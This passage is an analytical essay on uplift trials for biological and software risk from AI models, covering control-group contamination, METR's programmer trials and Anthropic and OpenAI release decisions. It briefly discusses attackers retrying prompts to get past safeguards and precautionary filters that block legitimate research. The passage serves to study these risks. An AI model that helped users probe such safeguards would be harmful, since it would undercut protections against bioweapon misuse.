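It is hard to tell how much of this disappointment came from poor prompting and how much from poor models. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior LLM experience changed the effect of access to the models on success at cell culture, and whether people who used the models more did better. Neither relationship was significant. But they could check only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks, and the trial was small for finding differences between subgroups.

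The computer-based trial provides clearer evidence that people did not make full use of the models' abilities. On a molecular biology test, novices with LLMs scored 25.3%, while LLMs working alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, novices with LLMs scored 42.2% and LLMs alone scored 60.5%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the others probably rejected correct answers.

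But deferring to the model is not always the best strategy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. In the laboratory trial, the models frequently recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, so a participant who trusted them completely would have wasted materials and time. Novices are also poor judges of when to trust an answer. In the computer-based trial, people with LLMs who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

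A study underestimates uplift if attackers are more skilled with AI than its participants, or will become so. Such underestimates are especially dangerous for models whose weights are published. A study overestimates uplift if its participants are unusually skilled with AI. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial, for example, had experience testing language models and writing prompts.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest measuring participants' AI skill in advance, balancing it across the groups and offering training. Researchers can then report separate results for skilled and unskilled users. Skill may become less important as models improve, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2025 handled badly written prompts much worse than models from 2026 did.

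### Using the model now and in the years after release

People get better at using AIs with practice, and one interviewee said that current and future skill are often confused in uplift research. A trial may be designed to measure how well people use AIs for a task right now, but a developer deciding on a release often needs to know how well people will use the same model after several years of practice.

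Suppose a developer will publish a model's weights only if the uplift is below 10 percentage points. In its trial, 5% of people succeed without the model and 8% succeed with it, an uplift of 3 points, so the developer publishes the weights. Two years later, people have shared better prompts and built tools around the model, and 20% now succeed with it. If 5% would still succeed without it, the uplift is 15 points. The trial correctly measured what people could do at the time, but the developer was wrong to clear the model and can't take back the published weights.

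No trial can observe future users, but researchers can approximate them by training one group for several weeks and giving it the best available prompts and tools. A second group can use the model as ordinary people do now, and a control group can work without it. The ordinary users' results are more relevant to the risk over the next few months, and the trained users' to the decision whether to publish the model's weights. Testing the model alone can also reveal ability that current users don't make use of. On the molecular biology test, for example, users could almost have doubled their score by submitting the models' own answers.

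The trained group's results are still only a guide, because users may later find techniques that nobody knew at the time of the trial, or the training may produce more skill than most attackers ever acquire. Reporting those results as today's uplift would exaggerate the current risk.

### Results that age

Models change even faster than their users. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers the cost manageable because leading biology benchmarks cost a comparable amount. Time is the bigger problem, because developers may release several new models while researchers plan, run and analyse one trial.

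One interviewee pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun an uplift study on a new model, as they can with a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new participants. But benchmarks can become outdated too. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about AI models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real-world risks.

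Re-examining an old trial is a cheaper way to judge how outdated it is. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their analysis can't show how much greater, because novices might still struggle with the lab work even with better advice. But it does weaken any claim that the 2025 result rules out concerning uplift from a 2026 model.

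An outdated null result could hide a considerable risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, but the original trial, which made an uplift that large unlikely for the models of 2025, could not rule it out for later ones.

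Old results usually underestimate what newer models can do. They can also overestimate what a new release adds, because people may already have access to other capable models.

Updating the comparison each year can also hide a large total increase, a problem one interviewee compared to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose 4% of people succeed at a task with the best existing model, and the next three models raise the rate to 6%, 9% and 13.5%. Each rate is 1.5 times the one before, so no model crosses a threshold set at double the previous model's rate, even though the success rate has more than tripled overall. A fixed reference point, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's framework, shows the full increase. A developer can also compare the new model with the previous one if it wants to know what one more release would add.

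## Whether the comparison between groups holds

A trial with suitable tasks, participants and models can still give the wrong answer. The researchers may have compared the AI group with the wrong alternative. The groups may also differ in something besides access to AI, or they may use nearly the same amount of AI.

### Control conditions that match no real alternative

A new AI tool rarely replaces a single older one. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers already had simpler autocomplete tools, so a trial that compared Copilot with a bare text editor would overstate how much Copilot added.

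If the people in a control group have come to depend on AI, a trial can overstate what was gained by adopting it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, raise the possibility that programmers' own skills fade as they use AI. Suppose a programmer who has never used AI needs 10 hours for a job, while a similar programmer who has come to rely on it needs 8 hours with AI and 12 without. A trial that compares the second programmer's times with and without AI will find that AI cuts working time by a third, but the saving is only a fifth compared with the programmer who never used it. The first comparison measures what an employer would lose by withdrawing AI now, and the second measures what it gained by adopting AI.

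Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that researchers state which tool or way of working the AI displaces, and agree on standard control conditions for common settings. This would make studies easier to compare, but a developer that needs to compare a model with both internet access alone and rival models would still need two control groups.

### Control participants who use AI secretly

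Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but control participants in an uplift study can often open a chatbot on their phones. Paskov and colleagues call this contamination. They distinguish it from spillover, in which control participants benefit indirectly, for example when a classmate passes on a chatbot's advice. People in the AI group may also ignore the tool. All three problems make the groups more alike.

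Suppose the true success rate is 5% without AI and 15% with it. If 30% of the control group secretly use AI, the control group's success rate becomes:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%

If 40% of the AI group also ignore the tool, that group's success rate becomes:

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%

| What participants do | Control group | AI group | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the instructions | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3.0 |
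| 30% of controls use AI | 8% | 15% | 7 points | 1.9 |
| 30% of controls use AI, and 40% of the AI group do not | 8% | 11% | 3 points | 1.4 |

The calculation assumes that people who depart from the instructions are otherwise like everyone else.

In the last case, a developer with a threshold of 5 percentage points would clear the model even though the true uplift is twice the threshold. A larger trial would only estimate the misleading 3 points more precisely. A small trial would probably find no significant effect, because detecting a rise from 8% to 11% with 80% power takes about 1,500 people per group, compared with about 140 for the true rise from 5% to 15%.

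This bias weakens a rule-out claim but does not invalidate a positive finding. If AI made no difference, people would succeed 5% of the time whether or not they used it, so mixing users and non-users could not create an apparent uplift. Anyone using a positive finding to estimate risk should still treat the measured uplift as too low.

Whether unused AI is a flaw in a study depends on the decision the study informs. If ordinary users would also ignore the tool 40% of the time, 11% is the right success rate to use for them. A determined attacker would probably keep using it, so 15% is more relevant to a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

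### Models that change during a study

An AI company can change a model, or the filters around it, without telling the researchers who are studying it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed while planning a study that publicly available models could run code and install software tools. One of those models later began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

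Suppose a model provides an uplift of 10 percentage points until its provider tightens the filters halfway through a trial, and none afterwards. If equal numbers take part before and after the change, the trial will find an uplift of 5 points, which is wrong for both versions. If the change reaches everyone with AI at the same time, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get the new version earlier, differences between the versions can also be mistaken for differences between people.

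An average of 5 points would be especially misleading to a developer planning to publish the weights, because users could remove the filters and get the full 10 points. The average would be more useful for estimating how much the hosted product helped people during the trial.

Some researchers deliberately let the models change during a study, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. The trial's result reflects access to the leading models of summer 2025, and nobody can attribute it to any one of them.

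### Expectations that researchers cannot blind

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a placebo so that patients don't know which group they are in. Researchers can rarely make a convincing placebo for a chatbot, so participants usually know whether they have AI. Those with it may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may give up because they feel disadvantaged. Researchers can keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in, but this only guards against bias in the grading, not differences in effort.

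Unlike secret AI use, disappointment in the control group can create apparent uplift where none exists. Suppose AI has no effect and 10% of people who keep trying succeed. If a fifth of the control group gives up and everyone in the AI group keeps trying, only 8% of the control group will succeed, giving an uplift ratio of 1.25. A positive finding is less reliable if the control group put in much less effort than the AI group.

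The effect of participants' expectations sometimes belongs in the estimate. Someone using AI to plan an attack would know they had it, and the extra confidence might keep them going. A risk estimate should include that effect, but a developer trying to isolate the value of the model's advice should exclude it. It is harder to justify including the control group's disappointment, because an attacker without AI has not just been randomly denied it.

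### People who refuse or leave

People who refuse to join a trial change whom its results apply to, and those who leave because of the group they were assigned to can also bias the comparison between the groups.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and, if everyone stayed, 15 people with AI and 5 in the control group without it would succeed. Twenty people in the control group get frustrated and leave, none of whom would have succeeded. If the researchers count only those who stay, the control group's success rate rises from 5% to 6.25% (5 out of 80), and the uplift ratio falls from 3 to 2.4. Counting those who left as failures restores the correct ratio.

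Capable people may also leave the group working without AI, perhaps because they hate working that way. Suppose 15% of the AI group succeed, and 5 of the 100 people in the other group would succeed if everyone stayed, so the true ratio is 3. If 20 people leave the group without AI, including 3 of those 5, the ratio based on those who stay is 6. Counting the leavers as failures raises it to 7.5. Researchers therefore need to find out who left and why before deciding how to treat them in the analysis.

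### METR's trials of software developers

METR's research on programmers shows how these problems can grow as people come to depend on AI. Becker and colleagues ran METR's first trial with the AI tools of February to June 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who had each worked on a large open-source project, for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

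Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues checked several threats to the comparison:

- **Secret or unused AI.** Screen recordings showed AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Where it was allowed, programmers did not prompt a model in about 16% of recorded tasks. Both pull the result towards zero, so neither can explain a slowdown.
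- **Expectations.** Some programmers said the experiment led them to overuse AI, but the researchers found no clear difference between them and those who used it normally. Programmers also reported their own working times, but the recordings gave a similar slowdown.
- **Unfinished tasks.** Programmers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, despite having agreed to do so. Among those who completed all such tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

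These checks make the result credible for those programmers and tools, but they could not show how many heavy AI users had stayed away from the study. One participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another such study because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though no one had raised this concern during recruitment.

This reluctance became a much bigger problem in the second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

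METR considered these estimates unreliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some also found it hard to report their working time because they did other things while AI agents worked.

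Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving.

METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Better AI tools may explain some of the change from a slowdown in the earlier trial to an apparent speed-up in the later one. But METR also recruited from a wider range of projects and paid less in the later trial, so the trials can't show what share of the change came from better tools.

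### How people used the first result

Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not mean AI was unhelpful in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same programmers. But Fortune soon reported that the research challenged the prevailing story that AI makes workplaces more efficient, and The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) used it in an argument about productivity across the US economy. A trial of 16 programmers working on code they knew well is weak evidence for either claim.

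People also kept citing the result after newer tools had replaced the ones it measured. In a post updated in October 2026, Dubach still cites it under the headline *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. He acknowledges that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains, but that uncertainty does not support the headline. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that made the opposite mistake by citing the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from only the ten returning programmers, its interval included a slowdown, and METR had called the data unreliable.

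Even without better AI models, another trial might have found a different effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials would find if their effects varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. Its 95% credible interval ran from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more.

People also used the first result in debates about how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking this speedup was one of METR's priorities, according to its *June–August 2025 progress report*, and the trial was part of that work. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus contrasted the trial with anecdotes from employees of AI companies. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it did not measure those employees' work. AI research also involves choosing and interpreting experiments, which the coding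 tasks did not test.

Forecasts of AI progress can be very sensitive to this speed-up. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous forecast had, largely because its authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before then. They said it was unclear how much AI was actually speeding up research at the time.

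In August 2026, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project used METR's second trial to suggest a rough lower limit of 1.04 for the current coding speed-up at AI companies, though his own estimate was 2. The 1.04 comes from the trial's 4% reduction in task time (1 ÷ 0.96). The trial works better as a lower limit than as an estimate of the current speed-up, because the missing programmers and tasks probably made AI look less helpful. But the limit is not firm, since the confidence intervals included a slowdown and the participants did not represent engineers at AI companies.

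METR has also tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI:

- **Surveys.** METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, their median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. AI may let people finish many tasks that they would not otherwise have considered worth doing. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.
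- **Transcripts.** METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats this as a soft upper limit on their overall speed-up, since people choose to use AI on tasks where it helps.
- **Output.** METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. AI might have made coding much faster while extra code added little value, or coding might be only modestly faster while extra code was very valuable.

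Without a control group, each method depends on assumptions about what people would have done without AI. The results can help show whether a trial's estimate is plausible, but they can't replace the missing comparison.

### What the remedies cost in realism

Fixing the model version keeps the model from changing during a study. The AI company has to keep that version available, with the same filters and tools, and tell researchers if anything changes. However, participants can't switch to a better model the way real users would. This limitation matters least for a decision about published weights, because the fixed version is the one people would download. For a hosted product that changes every few weeks, the result may be for a version that nobody uses any more.

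Monitored devices make secret AI use harder. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops or blocking AI websites on the network. Neither stops someone from using AI on a phone at home, so strict enforcement requires supervised sessions. Supervision is practical for a task that takes an afternoon but not for a project that takes months, and people may work differently when someone is watching. With screen recordings, which METR used in its first trial, people can keep more of their usual tools, but researchers can detect cheating only after it happens.

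An amnesty lets participants admit after the study that they broke the rules, without losing pay. It reduces realism little if researchers announce it only once the work is finished. If participants know about it in advance, it may encourage cheating. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that researchers could exclude the data of people who confess, but this can make the groups less comparable. If the most determined control participants cheat, removing them leaves a less determined control group. Researchers can instead keep everyone in the main analysis and use the confessions to estimate how common cheating was.

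They can then adjust for non-compliance by dividing the measured uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups. In the earlier example, 60% of the AI group and 30% of the control group used AI:

3 points ÷ (0.6 − 0.3) = 10 points

This adjustment recovers the true uplift only if the researchers know how many people used AI. If only a third of the controls who used AI admit it, the researchers will think that 10% of controls did and calculate an uplift of 6 points. The adjustment also increases uncertainty. An interval of 0 to 6 points becomes 0 to 20, which may be too wide for a rule-out claim.

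The method assumes that being assigned to a group affects success only through AI use. This assumption would fail if disappointment at being in the control group affected participants' success. The adjusted figure applies only to people who use AI when allowed and abstain when forbidden. In the example, they make up 30% of participants. The figure leaves out people who would use AI whatever the rules, and real attackers may be more like them.

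Staggered roll-outs avoid asking people to give up a tool they already have. AI companies often release products in stages, so researchers can compare people who have access with similar people who are still waiting. They can study ordinary work with ordinary tools this way, but have less control over the tasks and over which other AI models people use. The comparison is fair only if the order of release is unrelated to people's ability or motivation. A company can meet this condition by starting with a randomly chosen half of its customers, but would break it by starting with the most enthusiastic ones. Staggered roll-outs are also unsuitable for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because some people already have the model by the time the evidence arrives.

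Researchers can also stagger sessions within a trial to keep the groups from sharing advice, but they then risk a new free AI tool appearing between one group's session and the other's.

METR is considering other ways to reduce refusals and withheld tasks. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments could persuade more people to work without AI, but shorter experiments would reveal less about long projects. Setting the tasks would prevent programmers from withholding those that AI speeds up most, but they would be doing assigned tasks instead of their real work. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But recruitment would be harder, since the control group would have to give up AI completely, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect.

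## Evidence for holding, restricting or allowing a release

Even a well-run comparison leaves some doubt about how much a model helps people, and the developer's release policy determines what happens then. The policy may be to release the model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or to add safeguards unless someone shows that it is safe.

Anthropic followed the second policy in 2025. As Anthropic explained when it first applied the rule, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. A study could therefore justify safeguards without finding any uplift. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the same trial might lead to any of three decisions:

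| 95% interval for the uplift | Claim it supports | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 30 points | The model is above the threshold | Add safeguards, or hold the release if they would not be enough |
| −2 to 18 points | Neither | Add safeguards as a precaution |
| −3 to 6 points | The model is below the threshold | Release without additional safeguards |

A decision to hold a release also depends on how well the safeguards work. A trial of an unrestricted model can't show this, so the developer needs separate tests of the safeguards.

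### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May 2025, Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about two models after testing both in the same small trial. According to the models' system card, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

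Anthropic judged that the risk would remain acceptable at an uplift ratio of up to 2.8, but that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out dangerous uplift. A developer that looked only at the average would have cleared the model. Anthropic's earlier models had needed only AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, which added filters for dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights.

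The data support that decision. Anthropic does not explain what the ± figures mean, but treating them as standard deviations gives the narrowest plausible interval. With nine people per group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio would then run from about 1.7 to 3.7, which includes values well above the acceptable limit.

The trial probably could not have shown that Opus 4 was clearly dangerous, however well people did with it. Scoring five times the control group's 25% would have required a score of 125%, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. If raw uplift means the difference between the scores, an uplift of 0.8 would have required 105%. Neither condition was achievable unless the scale went beyond 100%.

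Every participant also made critical mistakes, and Anthropic considers written plans much weaker evidence than real-world attempts. The trial is therefore a poor basis for claiming that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon, though Anthropic did not need that claim to add safeguards.

Anthropic did need to rule out dangerous uplift to release Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections, and the evidence for doing so was thinner. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the interval for Sonnet 4's ratio is about 1.1 to 2.6, just inside the limit. If they are 95% margins of error, the upper end is about 3, and the trial does not rule out dangerous uplift. Participants also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one.

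The automated tests were also inconclusive. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out dangerous ability, scores above 80% as evidence for it, and scores in between as a reason for more testing. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. Anthropic says the model stayed below the 80% threshold, but only scores below 50% would have ruled out dangerous ability. Anthropic therefore cleared Sonnet 4 largely on expert judgement. Deloitte's experts found it similar to an earlier model that Anthropic had already cleared, and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

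Anthropic also said it could confidently rule out that Opus 4 had reached the next threshold, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. It ran no uplift trial for this claim. Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor on computational biology tasks, and red-teamers thought it was unlikely to help experts much with new weapons. These results are reasonable evidence that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, but Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary.

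### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision without an uplift trial when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI treated it as having reached the High threshold for biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

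OpenAI relied on automated tests and expert opinion:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. However, every model it was compared with also scored above the human average of 40%.
- On questions about correcting laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but below the median expert.
- On ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favoured the agent.
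- Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills. They also found errors that could cost a semi-experienced person months.

None of this shows that the agent had crossed a threshold defined by help to novices. OpenAI mainly argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is a good reason to add safeguards, because even a small improvement matters that close to the threshold.

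The argument also casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to clear earlier models. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the system card, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift. ChatGPT agent performed similarly to o3 on most of OpenAI's tests, so if the evidence was too weak to clear the agent, it was probably too weak to clear o3.

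After OpenAI classed the agent as High, its case for release depended on the safeguards. AI Lab Watch reports that the model's training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs in one test and 97% in another, while an automated monitor achieved 84% in a third. These percentages apply to single inputs, but an attacker can keep trying. If one dangerous request in 50 got through, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's threat analysis assumed that a successful attacker would have to persist for weeks or months. An uplift trial could test that assumption by giving participants the protected product and enough time to look for ways around the safeguards.

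OpenAI used almost the same wording for its next flagship model, GPT-5, saying that it had no definitive evidence about the model and was treating it as High as a precaution.

### Weak evidence of danger and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight developers in June 2025. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low benchmark score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a model with a high score may or may not add serious risk. By 2025, models had beaten experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers could no longer use them to rule out danger.

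Many of the other tests were hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic, for example, published its uplift ratios but not the rubric behind them. The tests also barely covered hands-on skill or access to laboratories, the two obstacles sceptics consider most important. Few developers ran human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its table leaves out older studies, such as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

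Epoch AI's analysis still found Anthropic's precautions "largely justified". This is consistent with the criticism, because tests can fail to show that a model is dangerous without showing that it is safe. The tests covered a fair part of the process of making a weapon, and their results left the danger plausible.

The case for precaution is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do more harm than putting safeguards on a safe one. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he was not sure that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called OpenAI's precautionary decision an example for other developers. Anthropic's further reason for precaution was that using the safeguards before it was certain they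 were necessary let it find and fix their weaknesses.

Precautionary filters also sometimes block legitimate research, and a temporary measure can become permanent if nobody runs a study that could justify lifting it. In 2025, Anthropic said that it might remove Opus 4's safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. By June 2026, it was classing a new model as above the equivalent threshold by default, unless it had compelling evidence otherwise. This default is sensible when each model is more capable than one the company could not show to be below the threshold. But the threshold then no longer distinguishes one leading model from another, and the important question becomes whether a model has crossed the next threshold.

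Ho and Berg also warn that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates more work. This incentive is strongest when a developer wants to clear a model. Outside testers can help if they have enough access and independence. SecureBio, which tests models before release, asks for versions without safety filters and says publicly when its access was inadequate. It does not accept payment that depends on the results, and developers cannot remove unfavourable findings from its reports.

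### Mythos 5 and the threshold for new weapons

Anthropic's June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 was harder because it cleared a model that the company itself placed near the threshold. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. The automated results were mixed. The model scored 77% and 91% on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. It scored 56% on a set of virology questions, compared with 22% for experts. It fell short of even the lower level of concern on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. These results and the opinions of red-teamers are more than enough to show that Anthropic could not rule out CB-1.

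CB-2, which concerns new weapons, requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The human studies behind the verdict were very small:

| Study | Participants | Result | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Six pairs, each with a biologist and an LLM expert | Two of the three pairs without a plant specialist beat all three pairs with one | None |
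| Planning a catastrophic biological attack | Five teams of three | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps | None reported |
| Planning an attack with a new chemical agent | Ten chemists with PhDs | The seven with the model did better than the three without it | Three people with the internet only |

Anthropic considered the crop study its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability, because it suggested that Mythos 5 could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Pairs without a specialist took the top two places, but this would happen by chance one time in five if all six pairs were equally good. Every pair also had the model, so the study cannot show whether specialists would have had an advantage without it, or how large that advantage would have been. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI instead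 of 16 hours, but nobody measured this.

Most of the evidence against CB-2 came from reviewers, who found that Mythos 5 combined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also tended to carry out flawed plans even after identifying the flaws. Anthropic gave less weight to the strong test results because AI systems often do worse in real work than in tests, and users needed considerable scientific and LLM expertise to get the most from the model.

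These reasons to doubt that Mythos 5 could replace a leading specialist are plausible but not conclusive. Anthropic said the model might already be able to do this in a few areas. Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new biological weapon. That might have been enough to cross the threshold Anthropic used until May 2026, which covered help to expert-backed teams.

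Anthropic's actions were more cautious than its verdict, and close to what a developer would do if it could not rule out CB-2. It added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to offer the full biological capabilities only to vetted users. But the filters do not protect against theft of the weights. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, although it did not think such states were making this a priority. The verdict on CB-2 matters most if the weights are stolen, because no filter would limit what the thief could do.

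The verdict also affected later models. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed CB-2, partly because it judged that the model's chemical and biological risk was no higher than Mythos 5's. Comparing a new model with one already cleared is quick, but it carries over any mistake in the first decision. Opus 5 received the same protections as Opus 4.8, which came out before Fable 5's new biology filters. A finding that Opus 5 was no riskier than Mythos 5 would not by itself justify weaker safeguards than Fable 5's, because Anthropic considered those necessary for a model with Mythos 5's abilities.

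In September, Anthropic reached the same verdicts on Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty" about CB-2, and kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for the public version. That decision is easier to defend because the safeguards offer protection in case the CB-2 verdict is wrong.

### Trials that outlast the models

A large trial might have given Anthropic better evidence, but no developer can wait for one before every release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's laboratory trial. In a February 2026 post for METR, one of the researchers who ran the trial noted that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

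The post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. One trial could test several models, since most of the cost is in setup and recruitment. If constant evidence were needed, researchers could keep recruiting and assign new participants to each model as it came out.

Suppose researchers start a trial every six months, spend two months running it and take three months to publish. The results will concern models that are already five months old, and those models will be 11 months old by the time the next results come out. Until then, evidence about newer models has to come from benchmarks.

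They can do this safely when a new model scores no higher than one already cleared in a trial, provided the benchmark tracks the relevant ability. A higher score is harder to interpret. If a model scoring 40% provided an uplift of 2 percentage points and one scoring 60% provided 5 points, extending the trend in a straight line would give 8 points for a model scoring 80%. But the uplift might be 20 points if the newer model no longer makes the mistake that caused most projects to fail. Most leading models are meant to outperform their predecessors, so developers would face this problem regularly.

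Checking might also show that a benchmark is a poor guide to uplift, as Active Site's trial suggested. Developers would then have no fast test until someone designed a better benchmark.

METR's post limits the proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its safeguards. The proposal also does not work when the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial or when the wait is too long.

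This condition is essential. Suppose a mistaken clearance adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. If the next trial reveals the mistake after six months, the added risk is about 0.5%. If the developer has published the weights and the annual risk stays the same, the added risk over ten years is almost 10%.

Trials every six months are therefore a good way to correct decisions about hosted models, but not to justify publishing weights. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because they can take months to build.

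### Amazon's framework as a release gate

The threshold exceedance framework that Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published in July 2026 instead sets criteria in advance for who should take part in a study, which kinds of attack it should cover and which results count as a dangerous improvement.

The main criterion is material uplift: a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, in both writing and revising plans. One measure is enough, and the researchers apply the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. Three further criteria concern the model's instructions and the finished plans:

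- Experts rate at least 10% of sampled conversations as equal to expert teaching.
- More than 70% of plans involve at least one technical instruction from the model, which the researchers identify by keywords.
- Experts' average estimates of a plan's chance of success exceed historical rates for similar attacks.

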